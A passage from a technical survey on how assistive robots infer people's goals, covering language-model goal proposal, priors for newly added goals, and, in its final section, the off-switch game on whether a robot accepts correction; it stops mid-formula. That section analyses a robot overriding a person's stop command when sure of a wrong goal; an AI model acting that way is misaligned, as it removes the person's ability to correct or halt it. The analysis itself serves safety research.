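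The possible goals in Block Words are more limited than those in a kitchen. The researchers chose the goals from a dictionary that the models also had, which is why exact inference was possible. The experiment shows that a robot can search a long list of goals without scoring every one, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody could have written the list.

### Goals that come out of a conversation

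People often have goals that are easier to state than to list in advance. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines a setting for such goals. In an ordinary assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and share a reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot has to infer this from what the person does or says, usually by choosing among possible rewards that a designer fixed beforehand.

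In an open-universe assistance game, the state at time t includes the state of the world and a set of goals, and the robot doesn't know how many goals there are. The goals can change during the interaction, and the reward is the number of active goals that the robot has satisfied. For example, someone might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people, then add that it can't contain dairy. Once the flour is in the cart, buying flour is no longer a goal.

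Their method, GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses a language model for each part of the scheme. After each round of conversation, one call to the model proposes new sets of goals. Another call compares two sets and chooses the more likely one, given what the person has said. A clear win adds 2 points to the winner's total of wins, and a clear loss adds 2 to the loser's losses. If both sets seem likely, each gets 1 win, and if both seem unlikely, each gets 1 loss. The method then estimates how often a set would win:

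estimated win rate = (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

The robot acts on a set only if this estimate is at least 85% and its variance is low enough. Three clear wins and no losses are enough, since they give an estimate of 7/8, or 87.5%. With one clear loss, a set needs eight clear wins. The method drops sets with too many losses.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included rephrasings of the right answer, the pairwise comparisons ranked one of them first every time. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate, or for a probability for each, was right only 56 to 63% of the time. But when the model had to generate the candidates itself, the pairwise method was right 33% of the time, compared with 37% for asking a model to answer the question. Good ranking therefore helps little when the right goal isn't among the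 proposals, and you can't tell from a win rate that it's missing.

The main tests covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of programming task. A language model played the users according to written profiles, such as a busy marketing manager who wants a lemon cake and can't eat nuts. Other language models scored the results. In every kind of task, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that chose actions from the full conversation or a summary of it. GOOD cost slightly more per round, and its conversations usually took more rounds.

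This comparison favours GOOD because the researchers tried seven versions of it but only one of each alternative. GOOD also scored much higher on interpretability, but this was almost guaranteed because the scoring penalised any system that didn't display its goals. The more practical advantage is that a user can read a goal such as "don't buy dairy" and correct it before the robot acts. The researchers have not yet tested whether such corrections help real people.

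### Combining what a person says and does

GOOD ignores the person's physical actions. BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), Ghose and colleagues' method for cooking with a robot, uses both the person's words and actions. Suppose someone asks for a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water. The request makes pasta more likely than oatmeal, and boiling water makes it more likely than salad.

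At each turn, a language model summarises the conversation and actions so far in one sentence, then updates a list of plausible dishes. Another model scores how well each dish fits. The robot looks a few moves ahead and chooses the action with the most support across all the plausible dishes and the person's stated preferences. Because several dishes need the same pasta, the robot can help before it knows exactly which one the person is making.

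The researchers ran 967 simulated trials, each with one of 30 recipes and two preferences that matched it, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The recipes took 22.7 steps on average. The simulated people never made mistakes, so every extra step counted as the robot's mistake. In the results below, the robot did not have the list of recipes.

| Method | Mistakes per trial | Top guess right | Right dish in top three |
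|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only, small | 13.09 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Language model only, large | 11.40 | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

Most of the drop in mistakes came before the robot asked any questions. At that point, BALI's top guess was hardly more accurate than GOOD's, but BALI made about a third as many mistakes, probably because it planned for several dishes at once and the right one was nearly always among its top three. Asking questions improved the top guess much more than it reduced mistakes.

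The reported timing doesn't fit these accuracies. With questions, the last wrong guess reportedly came 6 to 7% of the way through a trial, on average. If every later guess was right, the top guess should have been right at least 93% of the time, but it was right only 75 to 79% of the time. The figures without questions are consistent, with the last wrong guess at 59.8% and an accuracy of 57.5%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the mistake counts are better evidence that the questions help than the claim that questions settle the goal almost immediately.

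BALI's accuracy was also oddly low when the researchers gave it the full list of 30 recipes, which should have made guessing easier. Its top guess was right only 64.0% of the time with questions, although it made just 1.64 mistakes per trial. Matching a freely worded guess to a recipe may have been more lenient than choosing the exact recipe from a list, which would make accuracy with and without the list hard to compare.

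There is very little evidence from real kitchens. Three people from the research group, who had not worked on the project, cooked with a real robot arm and mock ingredients. They said each action aloud so the robot didn't have to recognise it. In one trial, the robot started blending a smoothie before it had fetched all the ingredients. In another, it asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, correctly inferred that she was making a salad, and then poured in oil she didn't want.

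### Deciding when to ask

BALI asks a question when its uncertainty is greater than the cost of interrupting. It measures uncertainty as the entropy H of its belief over the dishes on its current list. The cost C is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, so that the robot doesn't pester the person. With n dishes on the list, the robot asks when

H > C · log n

The highest possible entropy for n dishes is log n, so the rule compares C with the entropy as a share of its maximum. Suppose C starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 over ten steps. If a robot gives one dish a probability of 70% and three others 10% each, its entropy is 68% of the maximum. The robot would wait until the seventh step after its last question, when C drops to 0.65.

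Because of the factor log n, adding very unlikely dishes to the robot's list can stop it from asking. If the list has only two dishes and they are equally likely, the entropy is at its maximum and the robot asks as soon as C falls below 1. Adding eight dishes with almost no probability hardly changes the entropy but more than triples the maximum, so the entropy is now only 30% of the maximum. With the same costs, the robot would never ask, although it is just as unsure between the first two dishes. A designer can avoid this by dropping very unlikely candidates before applying the rule.

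To choose a question, the robot estimates how much each one would reduce the entropy. Asking "warm or chilled?" separates oatmeal from a fruit parfait, whereas asking about fruit doesn't. For simplicity, the method assumes that all answers are equally likely, which can make a good question look harmful. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of oatmeal, and the person's answer matches her dish 90% of the time. Asking "warm or chilled?" would lower the entropy from 0.33 to an expected 0.18. But if the robot treats both answers as equally likely, it expects the entropy to rise to 0.38.

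Entropy also doesn't account for what the robot would do with the answer, so a robot could instead estimate how much time a question would save. Suppose again that the right help saves the woman 5 seconds and the wrong help delays her by 10. After her four steps south, a robot that knows only A and B is 96% sure of A. If she answers correctly 95% of the time, the robot calculates that asking whether she is going to A would save her 0.14 seconds on average. With "none of these" on the list, its belief in A is only 46%, and it calculates that the same question would save her 1.9 seconds. If answering takes her one second, only the robot with "none of these" on its list will ask.

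### Proposing goals for someone who is steering

In shared autonomy, a robot can learn from joystick commands, but it has to process them as they arrive. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a mobile robot with two arms. A vision-language model, which works with images as well as text, lists tasks that are possible in the scene, such as picking up a toy or going to a door. A second call to the model receives recent images of the robot's movements and chooses a task from that list. The system makes several of these second calls in parallel and offers help only if enough of them choose the same task.

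The user keeps steering while this happens. When the calls agree, the robot says its guess aloud and the user presses a key to accept or reject it. If she accepts, the robot does the whole task by itself and then returns control to her.

The images allow CASPER to use common sense about objects. In one test, the user was holding a jar of pasta and the robot's hand moved closer to a box of sweetener than to a pan. Methods that relied on distance chose the sweetener, while CASPER chose the pan.

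Thirteen people without disabilities used the robot to fetch and pour pasta, carry a toy to another table, and open several kinds of door. The two assisted alternatives inferred the target object from its distance to the robot's hand. One of them, RBII, also used Bayes' rule to combine these distances over time.

| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 s |
| Steering without help | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
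| RBII | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| HAT, distance only | 40.3% | 248.0 s |

Users also reported less work with CASPER than without help, though some found it slow to respond. In separate tests, requiring the calls to agree reduced the share of wrong guesses.

But agreement between calls isn't evidence that the right goal is on the list. The instructions for the second call restrict the model to the listed tasks, so it can't answer "none of these". If the list lacks the user's goal, every call can agree on the same wrong task. The user's key press then prevents the mistake, but with an interruption. The system's list is also limited because every task has to combine one of eight programmed skills with an object or place. It can't represent a preference about the path or style of a movement.

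### A particle filter with a language model

Fu and colleagues build on the particle filter more directly. Their system for a robot arm uses a language model as the transition model, the part of the filter that predicts how the person's goal may change. The language model receives a description of the objects in view and a history of completed and rejected goals. If the person has just opened the oven, it may propose putting food inside.

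The system collects many proposals from parallel calls and groups those that mean the same thing. To decide when it has enough, it uses an estimate by Good and Turing of the chance that another proposal would repeat an earlier one:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once) / (number of proposals)

The system stops collecting proposals when coverage reaches 95% and drops the goals that came up only once. Suppose the robot is holding a sponge, and the first proposal is to put it in the microwave. The next 19 are to clean the plate (9 times), wipe the counter (6 times) and put the sponge in the sink (4 times). Only one of the 20 proposals is a goal that came up once, so coverage is 1 − 1/20 = 95%. The system drops the microwave goal and assigns starting probabilities of 47% to the plate, 32% to the counter and 21% to the sink.

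Coverage therefore describes what the language model is likely to propose, which may not include what a user wants, such as microwaving a sponge. The formula gives a coverage of 100% if the first two proposals match, so a designer should also set a minimum number of proposals.

The user's commands then change the weights in real time. For each goal, the system compares the direction of her joystick command with the direction in which it would move the arm itself:

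P(command | goal) ∝ exp(β · [cosine of the angle between them + 1])

At β = 1, a command that exactly matches the robot's movement counts 2.7 times as much for a goal as one at right angles to that movement. When her commands fit none of the goals, the robot leaves her in full control and reports this to the language model, so that the model can propose different goals next.

To help with a goal such as "open the oven", the robot needs a program for the movement. A language model writes this program from simple commands, such as moving the hand to a position. If the user corrects the robot or does the task herself, the system records her movements and uses them to write a better program for next time.

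Fu and colleagues compared this system with CASPER, unassisted steering, and SAPS, which blends the user's commands with movements from a large pretrained model. Twelve people, aged 22 on average, tried all four on tabletop tasks, with 90 seconds for each. They told SAPS their goals aloud, while the particle-filter system had to infer them. CASPER and the particle filter used the same language model and started with the same skills.

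On tasks the designers had prepared for, the particle filter had a higher success rate and a lower total time than CASPER or SAPS. It also inferred the user's goal more accurately than CASPER did. On unfamiliar tasks, people succeeded about 67% of the time with SAPS and 100% of the time by their third attempt with the particle filter. Eight of the twelve participants ranked SAPS last, partly because it resisted their commands.

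The 100% figure needs some caution, because people repeated the unfamiliar tasks three times with the particle filter but not with the other methods, so practice may explain part of their improvement. On the first attempt the robot had no programs for these tasks, and the users did all the steering. People did about as well without any help, so the study shows that the system saves effort and doesn't get in the way, but not that it lets people do more than they could alone. Markers on the objects also prevented mistakes in recognising them.

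CASPER did well in its own study and poorly in this one, and the tasks may explain much of the difference. In the earlier study, people drove a robot between rooms for several minutes, so they gained a lot when CASPER took over a whole stage. The tabletop tasks in this study were short, which left less time to recover from an interruption or a wrong guess. On the unfamiliar tasks, CASPER also lacked the necessary skills and had no way to learn them. This study also used a different language model, which could have affected how often CASPER guessed correctly.

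### What language models add, and where they fail

With a language model, a designer doesn't have to write a list of goals for each new room. The model also produces goals in words, which people can read and reject. The studies differ in what the model does after it proposes goals.

| Method | What weighs the proposals | If none of them fits | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Words method | Probability of the person's moves | Proposes new words at every step | None, only letter statistics |
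| GOOD | A language model's comparisons | Can continue the conversation | Small GPT models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4-mini |
| BALI | A language model's scores | Can ask, but only if the scores are spread out | Phi-4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with FlowJudge for scoring |
| CASPER | Agreement between repeated calls | The user rejects the guess | GPT-4o |
| Fu and colleagues' particle filter | Direction of the user's commands | The user keeps full control | GPT-OSS-120B |

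Newer, stronger models now exist, so the reported accuracies may underestimate what the methods can do. Better models should propose more sensible goals and need less time for simple ones. They may not help someone whose goal is unusual, because sensible proposals are by definition the ones most people would want. The sponge example shows how a system can discard a rare goal even after the language model has proposed it.

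Simulated users make this weakness hard to measure. GOOD's profiles include a shopper who chooses dinner by reading tarot cards, but a language model plays her, and it may portray an eccentric shopper in ways another language model would predict. A language model also wrote the food preferences in BALI's simulations. A fairer test would let real people choose their own goals and count how often the right one appears among the proposals.

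A second weakness is that a language model's score for how well a goal such as "oatmeal" fits the whole interaction reflects how common oatmeal is and everything that happened earlier, as well as the person's latest action, so it isn't a likelihood. If a designer multiplies such scores after every step, the robot counts the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose the first action favours oatmeal over parfait by 60 to 40 and the next four favour neither. The belief in oatmeal should stay at 60%, but if the model rescores the whole history each time and gives 60 to 40 again, multiplying the five scores raises it to 88%.

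The robot can avoid this double counting by weighing the proposals by the person's actions, provided it knows how someone with each goal would act. That is easy to work out when the goals are places in a room and harder when they are dishes, because many sequences of steps lead to the same meal. When a designer has to rely on a language model's scores, the robot should recalculate its belief from the latest score instead of multiplying the scores together. It should also keep some probability on "none of these".

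Delay limits where these methods can work. BALI needed 12 to 14 seconds per step in its real trials, even with the small model. A woman walking at one metre per second would have reached the bookshelf before the robot made its first guess. The two steering systems run the language model in the background, so the particle filter can keep updating its weights while new proposals are being generated. The robot can then respond at once when the user switches between goals it already has, but it can't respond to a completely new goal until the next set of proposals arrives, and the user has to steer by herself until then.

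## How much belief to give a newly added goal

When a robot learns or generates a new goal, it must decide how probable that goal is compared with the ones already on its list. Bayes' rule cannot supply this starting probability, because it multiplies each goal's previous probability by a likelihood, and a new goal has no previous probability.

In the running example, the woman has taken four steps south. The robot started with 45% belief in A, 45% in B and 10% in "none of these". It now adds C at (0, −10), ten metres south of her starting point. Its belief in C can be 5% or 89%, depending on how it adds C.

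### Taking belief from "none of these"

The reserve hypothesis is the obvious source of belief for C, because C was one of the unlisted goals it stood for. Philosophers of science call such a reserve a catch-all hypothesis. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) builds on a proposal Abner Shimony made in 1970. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, they split the catch-all into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, then work out what the new hypothesis would have predicted about the evidence so far.

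In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes and tests them for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and 0.032% for a careless one. The inspector then thinks of a third explanation, that her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives all three explanations the same prior, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The prior still matters. If her prior for contaminated strips were 500 times lower than her prior for a careless kitchen, the odds would be about 6 to 1 in favor of contaminated strips.

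The robot can do the same by giving C half of the original 10% reserve and replaying the four steps. Those steps have a probability of 8.9% under C, 0.075% under A, 0.003% under B and 0.39% under the reserve's random choice. Multiplying each probability by its prior and dividing by the sum of the products gives the last column below. If the robot skips the replay, it moves five percentage points of its present belief from the reserve to C and leaves its other beliefs unchanged.

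| | Before adding C | C added without replay | C added with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45.6% | 45.6% | 6.7% |
| B | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| C | not listed | 5.0% | 89.1% |
| None of these | 52.6% | 47.6% | 3.9% |

Wenmackers and Romeijn would not put a number on the reserve, because they agree with Shimony that nobody can sensibly say how probable an unspecified hypothesis is or what it predicts. They compare only the listed hypotheses with each other. The odds of C over A after the replay, about 13 to 1, can be calculated without assuming what the reserve predicts. But a robot that has to decide whether to help needs an estimate of how likely it is that every listed goal is wrong, so its designer has to choose a number anyway.

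If the reserve has a definite size, each new hypothesis leaves less for the next, a problem the philosopher John Earman raised. If each new goal takes half of what remains of a 10% reserve, the first gets 5% and the tenth about 0.01%. After seeing the woman's four steps, the robot would give the tenth only about 2%, even if it fitted them as well as C does and none of the other new goals fitted at all. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the reserve's size undefined, but a working robot needs a number, so it has to refill the reserve from time to time.

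### Keeping the old goals in proportion

Economists have studied the same problem as a question about how people's choices should change when they discover new possibilities. Columbus, for example, could not have included an unknown continent among the possible results of his voyage. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, start from assumptions about rational choice, one of which is that learning of new options doesn't change how a person ranks lotteries she already understood. From these assumptions Karni and Vierø derive that a new possibility takes belief from the old ones in proportion to what they had. If the new goal gets a share p, each old goal i changes to

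new belief in i = (1 − p) × old belief in i

After the four steps, a robot with only A and B on its list assigns a probability of 96% to A and 4% to B. Giving C 5% lowers these to 91% and just under 4%, so A is still about 26 times as probable as B.

The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't determine p. In the table above, A is about 26 times as probable as B in every column, so the rule allows C to have a probability of 5% or 89%. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, makes this point in general and illustrates it with an urn. An agent expects a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with 1/4 and some new colour with 1/4. After she finds a green ball, she could give green 1/16 and keep 3/16 for further new colours. Red and blue keep their exact probabilities because green's 1/16 comes entirely from the 1/4 reserved for new colours. Karni and Vierø (2016)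 added such a reserve to their own earlier theory, as a belief about the chance of discovering something currently unimaginable.

Keeping the old ratios can also be wrong. Suppose B is a locked cupboard, and the robot discovers that its key hangs at C. Someone who wants to open the cupboard would fetch the key first, so the four steps south now have a probability of 8.9% under B as well. With the original priors and 10% on the reserve, the robot should now give B 98%, up from less than 2%. The old ratio between A and B no longer applies because the discovery changed what the robot expects of someone heading for B. A discovery can also eliminate an old goal, for example if the robot learns that the table it thought it saw at A was a reflection. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that rule out old possibilities.

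Schipper also objects that the rule relies heavily on a prior formed on an incomplete list. He suggests that the agent keep several priors and a degree of confidence in each. Suppose she is 90% confident in a prior that makes two old possibilities equally likely, and 10% confident in one that makes the first possibility twice as likely as the second. A discovery then splits the first prior into ten versions with 9% each, while the second prior keeps its 10%. If she always adopts the single most probable prior, she now switches to the second, and the ratio between the two old possibilities changes. This result depends on her picking one prior, and a robot that averages over its priors would keep the ratio.

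A reasonable default is therefore to keep the ratios between the old goals' probabilities the same, unless the discovery changes the behaviour the robot predicts for one of those goals. If it does, the robot should recalculate that goal's likelihood from the start of the walk.

### Letting past trips set the size of the reserve

In Schipper's urn, the green ball gets the same small share whether the agent has drawn one or only heard that green balls exist. A Dirichlet process also uses what has happened so far. It is a probability model in which the number of different goals can keep growing. Statisticians usually explain it as a Chinese restaurant process, in which each new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits down at an empty one. For a robot, the customers are trips and the tables are goals. After n trips, n_k of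 which went to goal k,

P(next trip goes to k) = n_k / (n + κ)

P(next trip goes to a new goal) = κ / (n + κ)

The number κ sets how much probability the model gives to a new goal. Suppose κ is 1 and the robot has seen the woman make nine trips, six to A and three to B. For her tenth trip, it gives A a probability of 60%, B 30% and a new goal 10%. After 99 trips, all to A or B, the probability of a new goal falls to 1%.

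This deals with Earman's problem because the reserve depends on how many trips the robot has seen, not on how many goals it has added. If the tenth trip goes to C, the eleventh has a 1/11 (9%) chance of going to another new goal and the same chance of going to C. A designer can choose κ from records of similar homes. The expected number of different goals in 100 trips is about five with κ = 1 and about eight with κ = 2.

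Two methods from 2012 brought this idea into inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim) uses a Dirichlet process to group demonstrations that seem to share a reward, so nobody has to specify the number of rewards in advance. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How) divides demonstrations into parts, each with a simple subgoal. Both methods compare two possible explanations for each piece of behaviour, a goal already in use and a new one.

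The model also needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible new goal before the robot has seen anyone pursue it. If the goals are places, this could be a uniform distribution over the floor. The formula treats trips as interchangeable, so it ignores when they happen. If the woman goes to the coffee machine every morning and the printer every afternoon, the robot should keep separate counts for each time of day.

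### Preferring simpler goals

The prior can also depend on the length of the goal's shortest description. A goal that takes L bits to describe gets a prior proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves it. If each additional feature in a cost function takes ten bits to describe, the robot should add one only if it makes the person's behaviour about a thousand times as probable.

Giving goals with longer descriptions a lower prior protects the robot from goals that merely record what the person did. For example, the "goal" of walking exactly four steps south gives the observed steps a probability of 100%, so with a 5% prior and a replay the robot would be 99% sure of it. But with four directions to choose from, describing a path takes two bits per step. Four steps take eight bits, so the prior is at most 1/256, or 0.39%, which is also the probability of taking those four steps at random.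 A goal that only repeats the path therefore has no advantage over the reserve's random walker, however long the path is.

Description length works less well for everyday goals. "Make tea" takes longer to describe than "touch the wall" because it involves more steps and objects, but far more people want tea. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection also applies, since absurd explanations of behaviour can have very short descriptions. If a designer knows how often people pursue each goal, those frequencies make a better prior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based the prior in their word-guessing task on how common each word is in English. A length penalty is most useful for learned cost functions, where there are no frequencies to count and a flexible function can fit almost any demonstration.

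### When the same steps suggest and support a goal

The 89% for C is too high if the robot chose C by extending the woman's path. Her steps south would then be why C is on the list, and the replay would count the same steps again as evidence for it. If she had walked south-west, the robot would have put the new goal in the south-west and become just as sure of it.

Suppose the robot could have proposed any of 20 places spaced evenly around a circle with a ten-metre radius. Two of them are A and B, so the other 18, including C, are unlisted. If the robot gives 5% to whichever unlisted place she walks toward, it is behaving as if each of the 18 had 5%. That adds up to 90%, but the robot had set aside only 10% for all unlisted places.

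Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that a hypothesis made to fit past data can gain substantial belief from a small prior. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and an observer already has the correct hypothesis. After ten tosses, someone proposes a rival that predicts exactly the sequence observed. With a prior of only 1 in 200, the rival gets more than 10% of the observer's belief, even though its next prediction may be completely wrong.

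A limited reserve doesn't prevent this. Sterkenburg and de Heide construct a case in which each new hypothesis gets half the prior of the one before. Earman feared that such late hypotheses would get too little belief, but this case shows that they can also get too much. The longer the observer waits before adding a hypothesis, the smaller the probability that the existing hypotheses give to the whole record, while a new hypothesis made to fit the record gives it 100%. If the waits are long enough, every new hypothesis gets much of the belief despite its tiny prior, and the observer's predictions never settle on the right ones, even though the true hypothesis has been on the list throughout.

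#### Spreading the prior

The most direct remedy is to divide the 5% among all the places the robot might have proposed, then replay the walk for each. Each of the 18 places starts with 0.28%. After the four steps, C has 18%, its two nearest neighbours on the circle have 13% each, and all 18 places together have 61%, compared with 24% for A. The robot has good reason to think the woman is going somewhere unlisted, but much less reason to think she is going to C.

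Replaying the steps is valid because the result is the same as if all 18 places had been on the list from the start. A Dirichlet process with a uniform base distribution avoids the problem in the same way. The robot should count only the places it could have proposed. If its camera saw only three objects in the room before she moved, it needs to divide the 5% among only those three.

#### Correcting for how the robot proposes goals

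Scoring every possible place can take too long, so a robot may score only a few proposed places. It can use Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' correction, which divides a goal's weight by the probability that the proposer would suggest it. If a proposer suggests C half the time and one of the other 17 places the rest of the time, the corrected weights still give C 18% on average over many proposals. With only a few proposals, the result depends heavily on which places the proposer suggests.

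The correction requires the prior to be C's 0.28% rather than the full 5%, because dividing by the proposal probability cannot fix a prior that already reflects the walk. It also requires the proposer to have some chance of suggesting every plausible goal. If the proposer only ever suggests the spot straight ahead, C gets 31% instead of 18%, because the neighbouring places are never compared with it.

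The probability that a language model will propose a particular goal is hard to calculate. Fu and colleagues base the initial belief in each goal on how often the model proposes it, then update that belief using only later commands. This avoids replaying commands that may have prompted the proposal. But a goal that the model proposes often starts with a high belief, even if the user is unlikely to want it.

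#### Waiting for new evidence

A robot that doesn't know what else it might have proposed can ignore the old steps and judge C only on what she does next. Sterkenburg and de Heide recommend a version of this. They treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the observer did, so it enters at its prior, unaffected by the old evidence. They prove that, with a limited reserve, the observer's prediction of the next observation then approaches the true probability once the true hypothesis is on the list, however many false ones arrive later. The proof covers long sequences of observations with two possible outcomes each, so it gives no guarantee for a ten-second walk. Even on a walk that short, though, ignoring the old steps keeps the robot from favoring a goal made to fit them.

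The table compares the methods if the woman keeps walking south.

| How the robot adds C | Belief in C after 4 steps | Belief in C after 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full 5% on C, with replay | 89% | 99.8% |
| 5% spread over 18 places, with replay | 18% | 62% |
| Full 5% on C, new steps only | 5% | 71% |

If the robot uses only the new steps, its belief in C passes 50% after the seventh step, three metres before she arrives. The 71% after eight steps is somewhat too high, because this robot has left C's neighbours off its list. With the prior spread out, C has only 62%, but the 18 unlisted places together have 98%.

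Spreading the prior is better when the robot can list the alternatives, because it counts all the evidence exactly once. Waiting suits goals with no clear set of alternatives, such as a cost function that a neural network has just learned from five demonstrations. Those demonstrations shouldn't also count as evidence that the person wants that task today. In both cases, asking the person can replace several steps of watching. If the woman says she is going to C, and people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, the probability of C rises from 18% to 80%, or from 5% to 50%.

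### Merging duplicates

A robot that keeps adding goals will sometimes add the same one twice under different names, such as "go to the bookshelf" and "walk to the shelf". Both predict the same movements, so no behaviour can distinguish them. If each enters with its own 5%, using up the whole reserve, the two together reach 96% after a replay, compared with 89% for a single entry, and the robot is more confident only because it counted the same goal twice.

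Dividing the 5% between the two names corrects the total but can keep the robot from acting. Each name ends up with about 45%, so a system such as Fu and colleagues', which starts to help when one goal passes 80%, would not act. Splitting also causes the switch in Schipper's example, where the favoured prior lost its lead only because it was divided into versions. Merging duplicates and adding their beliefs before choosing a goal solves this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues merge identical guesses after every action, and Fu and colleagues group equivalent proposals, which has the same effect.

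Goals that only look alike so far should stay separate. The woman would take the same walk to fetch a book as to dust the shelf, but she needs different help when she arrives. How finely to distinguish goals depends on what the robot does with them. A drone can treat C and its two neighbours as one region to avoid, with a combined belief of 44%, but an arm that has to reach one of them can't group them this way. Comparing learned cost functions by the movements they lead to is safer than comparing their weights, because the overall size of the weights is arbitrary.

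### Dropping goals without losing them

Removing improbable goals saves computation and leaves fewer goals to tell apart, but a robot can remove the right one too early. A particle filter can do this by chance when it redraws its guesses. After the replay, the robot's belief in A is 6.7%. If it redraws 20 guesses independently, A disappears 25% of the time, and with 50 guesses, 3% of the time. A cap on the belief in any one goal, such as Fu and colleagues' 95%, reduces this risk by always leaving some belief for the others.

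When the robot drops a goal, it should return that goal's belief to "none of these". Otherwise that belief goes to the remaining goals, and the robot becomes more certain of them without having seen anything new. The returned belief can also be given to goals added later.

The robot should keep a record of the person's steps as well, so that it can replay them if a dropped goal comes back. If it replays the whole record for new guesses at every step, the computing time grows with the square of the length of the walk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that reusing earlier calculations makes this growth close to linear in practice, and that a variant that forgets old observations guarantees linear growth.

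A goal that is unlikely today may still be common for this person. If she walks south this morning, the robot can drop B for the rest of the walk, but it should keep B's count of three past trips and put B back on the list tomorrow. The robot can delete a goal permanently once that goal makes up a very small share of all her trips. A place she visited once in 200 trips has a starting belief of about half a percent, and that half percent is more useful if the robot reserves it for somewhere new.

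## Whether a robot with the wrong goals still accepts correction

A robot can become sure of a wrong goal however carefully it weighs its goals, so the person has to be able to stop it. An emergency stop that cuts the power works whatever the robot believes, but the robot's software has to interpret a push, a joystick command or a spoken "stop". If the robot is sure enough that it knows the person's goal, it can treat the correction as the person's mistake. One proposal is to keep the robot unsure of the person's objective, so that it has a reason to accept correction.

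### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this proposal into the assistance game, in which a person and a robot share one reward. The game specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, both players' actions, and θ, which describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each θ in a set Θ.

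The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she doesn't consider what the robot will do next, she makes two paperclips. A robot that expects her to work this way infers a clear preference for paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.9. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

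Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ, the person's goal. But the robot considers only the goals in the set Θ. If the person's goal isn't in Θ, the robot maximises the wrong reward, even though it aims to help her.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the question of correction to a single decision. A robot is considering an action with a value U to the person, which she knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. With π(U) as the probability that she lets it go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

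Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's belief. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +40 and 0.4 to it being worth −60. Acting at once is worth 24 − 24 = 0 on average. If she always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.

| What the robot believes about the action | Act at once | Wait, if she never makes a mistake | Wait, if she makes a mistake 10% of the time |
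|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +40, 40% chance of −60 | 0 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Certain of +40 | 40 | 40 | 36 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both a good outcome and a bad one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model people with limited rationality and again find that a system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

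When people make mistakes, the robot's uncertainty has to outweigh them. For a belief about U that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(she overrides the robot's best guess)

where π′(U) measures how quickly she becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, for example because of lightning. The term before it is what the robot gains because her choice depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger. The car is sure that it should drive to the preschool and the toddler's choices say little about U, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

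A designer could make the robot less certain than its evidence justifies, which would strengthen its incentive to wait. In simulations, this made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Removing the bad possibility

In the table's second row, −60 is missing from the robot's candidates. The robot expects 40 from acting and only 36 from waiting, so it overrides her. Its calculation is correct for the candidates it has, but they leave out the reason for her correction. If the action is really worth −60, she loses 60, although she would have stopped the robot nine times out of ten.

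A low probability for the bad outcome can have the same effect. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, G the gain if it is good, L the loss if it is bad, and e the probability that she makes a mistake either way. Waiting beats acting if

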